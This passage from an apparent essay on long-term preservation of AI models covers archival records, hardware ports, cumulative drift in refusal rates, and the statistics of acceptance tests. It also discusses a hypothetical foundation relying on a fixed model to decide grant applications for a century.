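Some of these records are rarely available, even for models that their developers call open. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists seven things that together determine how a trained model behaves: the training code, the data, the training settings, the random numbers drawn, the software tools, the hardware and the weights. The Open Source AI Definition, a 2024 standard, requires the code that trains and runs a system, its weights and information about its data. The top tier of a stricter framework requires 17 components. Hatta finds that even a developer who releases all 17 can't guarantee that someone else will get bit-identical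 results.

Hatta is mainly concerned with people who want to retrain the same model, but an archive that has the weights doesn't need the training data or the random numbers. It still needs the software tools and the hardware, and Hatta proposes that developers record both in a form that others can check against a hash. Alternatively, they could distribute the model with libraries that remove the differences between machines. Hatta's list doesn't include the prompt template, the sampler or the system prompt, so an archivist who followed it exactly couldn't recreate the service.

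Such details are easy to lose. Within about a year of Thinking Machines' experiment, Hatta attributed the thousand identical answers to Qwen3-8B, but they came from Qwen3-235B. Qwen3-8B was used only in the speed test.

Hatta also suggests that independent bodies rerun published models and post hashes of the results. A hash can confirm that an emulator is exact, but it can't be used to check a port, whose bits will differ anyway. To test a port, engineers need the original outputs rather than hashes of them, preferably with the logits. They can then measure how far the port's scores are from the original's, much as *DiFR* does with a host's answers.

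These records can take up much less space than the model's weights. Suppose an archive keeps 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, enough for a 95% chance of including a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers. For each token, it stores the 100 highest logits, using 8 bytes for each logit and its token ID. The total is 24 gigabytes, compared with 200 gigabytes for 100 billion weights in a 16-bit format.

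The archive needs harmless and harmful requests, long problems, tool calls and cases that the model finds hard to decide. Anthropic's retirement interviews are also recorded outputs, but a few conversations about a model's own deployment can't replace this broader test. Engineers should also run each prompt several times on the original model. A model with random sampling often gives different outputs for the same prompt, as Moonshot AI found with Kimi K2, and engineers have to know how much the outputs vary before they can judge a port.

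The archive also needs instructions that a stranger can follow. Rothenberg recommends writing them in plain text that people can read without special software, because readers need the instructions to open everything else. Later archivists may have to convert the text as character formats change, and he insists that the conversion be reversible.

Copyright may also be an obstacle. NVIDIA's matrix library is proprietary, and an archive that takes over from a failed company may have no right to use the company's copy. Rothenberg suggested negotiating free use of obsolete software or extending the law on fair use to cover it. Bearman thought creating a trusted agency to collect and manage proprietary specifications would be enormously difficult.

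### Ten migrations in a row

Suppose an institution ports a model every four years and accepts each port if its refusal rate is within 5 percentage points of the previous one's. After forty years it has accepted ten ports. If $s_i$ is the change at port $i$, the total drift is

$$D = s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_{10}, \qquad |s_i| \le 5.$$

If every port shifts the model's behavior in the same direction by the full amount its test allows, the total drift is 50 points. A model that originally refused 80% of a set of requests would then refuse only 30%, even though every port had passed its test.

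If each step is 5 points but its direction is random, the steps partly cancel. The standard deviation of the total is then

$$5 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 16 \text{ points}.$$

Under these assumptions, the tenth port would be at least 20 points from the original about a third of the time. If each step could instead fall anywhere between −5 and +5 with equal probability, the standard deviation after ten ports would be about 9 points.

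| How the institution accepts a port | Assumption about the steps | Distance of the tenth port from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 points of the previous port | Always 5 points, same direction | 50 points |
| Within 5 points of the previous port | Always 5 points, random direction | Typically 16 points |
| Within 5 points of the previous port | Any size up to 5 points, random direction | Typically 9 points |
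| Within 5 points of the original's records | Any | At most 5 points |

A correct port that keeps the original number format will probably change the model's behavior much less. When Yuan and colleagues ran one model in BF16 on six A100 configurations, its average scores stayed within a point of one another. Larger changes are more likely when a port also changes the number format. Rounding to 4 bits shifted two of Kaya's models by 6 and 10 points, so both would have failed a 5-point limit. The people involved could also cause successive ports to drift in the same direction. If users complain mainly about refusals and engineers adjust each port until the complaints stop, every port will refuse a little less than the one before.

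Comparing each port with the original's records keeps small differences from adding up over successive ports, because the limit then applies to the total difference. Two successive ports can still differ by 10 points if one is 5 above the original and the next is 5 below. A user who has used only those two ports may reasonably say that the model has changed.

Engineers should also start each conversion from the archived weights rather than from an earlier port, just as Mellor and colleagues recommend converting documents from the original. Suppose the archive holds a weight of 0.26. One port uses a format with levels 0.1 apart and stores the weight as 0.3. A later port uses levels 0.08 apart. Converting the archived 0.26 to this format gives 0.24, an error of 0.02, while converting the earlier port's 0.3 gives 0.32, an error of 0.06.

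An institution needs to convert each port from the archived weights and compare its outputs with the original's. Even with correct weights, engineers can copy a faulty template or sampler from one port to the next, and only the comparison would reveal the fault. If they convert from the previous port instead of the archive, the comparison will eventually fail and they will have to go back to the archive.

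A test of the 5-point limit must also allow for chance. If 10% of prompts change outcome, a test with 500 prompts has a standard error of 1.4 points. The standard Kaya used requires the whole 90% interval to lie inside the limit, so the port passes only if the measured shift is below about 2.7 points. With 5,000 prompts, the measured shift can be as large as 4.3 points.

An average can hide a large change in a small group of cases. If a tenth of the prompts concern medicine and the refusal rate for those falls by 50 percentage points, the overall rate falls by only 5. The institution therefore needs separate limits for the subjects that matter to it. It also needs to keep some of the reference prompts secret until each test, because engineers who know all of them may tune a port to match those answers and little else.

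### The same rules for generations

A model that never changes could, in principle, apply the same rules long after the people who wrote them have died. Suppose a foundation wants a model to decide which grant applications fit its charter for the next century. Applying the same rules could mean that identical applications get identical rulings in any year, or that the model approves the same share of each kind of application even if some individual rulings change.

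There is better evidence for the second. Yuan and colleagues' averages suggest that correct ports in the same number format barely change a model's overall success rate. But those averages come from small models solving mathematics problems on NVIDIA chips over a short period. Nobody has tested whether judgements about a charter would be as stable, and no language model of the current kind is ten years old yet.

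To give identical rulings, the model must compute identical bits, or at least pick the same top token at every step. Batch-invariant kernels can ensure this on one type of chip with fixed software. Once those chips are gone, the foundation needs an exact emulator or arithmetic that every chip can reproduce. Cankaya has shown that an emulator can match a whole model of 4 billion weights when it processes a text of 250 tokens. That result nearly covers a model that reads a short application and answers only "yes" or "no", but not one that reads a long file or writes out its reasoning before it decides.

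A port that produces similar averages may be good enough for the foundation but unfair to applicants. Suppose the model approves 60% of applications, and a new port changes 10% of the decisions, equally in both directions. The approval rate is still 60%, but 5% of all applications, or one in eight of those originally refused, would now be approved, so anyone turned down before the port has good reason to submit the same application again.

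The foundation can make rulings more stable without exact arithmetic by having the model consider each application 101 times with random sampling and taking the majority ruling. If the model approves a certain application 60% of the time, two single rulings agree only 52% of the time, but two majority rulings agree about 96% of the time. This doesn't help when the model is almost evenly divided. The foundation could then have a person decide, since the model has no clear ruling to preserve.

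Voting between copies serves a different purpose, which is to stop any single operator from changing a ruling by tampering with one machine. Three institutions could each run a copy and accept a ruling only if all three agree. If the copies run on different chips and must produce the same text, there will be many false alarms, particularly with long answers. Comparing only the final rulings is better, but close cases will still cause some false alarms. Suppose 5% of applications are so close that each copy is equally likely to rule either way. The three copies will then disagree on 3.75% of all applications without any fault or fraud.

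Identical hardware and software, with batch-invariant kernels, would remove those disagreements. But three identical systems may also share a compiler fault and agree on the wrong ruling, while different systems are more likely to expose the fault. Integer-only arithmetic would let the institutions use different systems without the disagreements, since separately written programs on different chips should still produce the same numbers. With any of these setups, all the copies have the same weights, so a vote can't correct a misjudgement that comes from the model itself.

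Even exact computation can't keep the results constant if the inputs change. Suppose the model approves 90% of applications from schools and 30% of those from companies. If schools send 80% of the applications, the overall approval rate is

$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%.$$

If their share later falls to 40%, the rate drops to 54%, although the model and its software are bit-for-bit identical. The foundation may be satisfied with this, because the model still treats each kind of applicant as before. Adjusting the model to bring the rate back to 78% would be a mistake.

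New kinds of input are harder. An application from 2070 may refer to laws, professions and technologies that didn't exist when the model was trained, and words in the charter may have changed meaning. The reference outputs can't show how the original would have handled such cases, because nobody ran the original on them. An exact emulator could show how the original would have ruled, but not whether the founders would have wanted that ruling.

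Changes in how the input is prepared can have a similar effect. Procter lists access to input data as one of the problems in preserving physics models, because that data depends on the detector's condition. The foundation's model would likewise depend on the program that turns application forms into text and on any search tool that supplies background information. If the program starts leaving out a field, or the search returns different pages, the prompt will change and the model may rule differently.

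A model that always gives the same ruling on the same application is also easier to exploit. Applicants can try many wordings and share the ones that succeed, and a wording that gets a weak application approved will keep working until the system changes. The foundation would need some way to overrule the model or amend its instructions, and each amendment would change the inputs to every later ruling.
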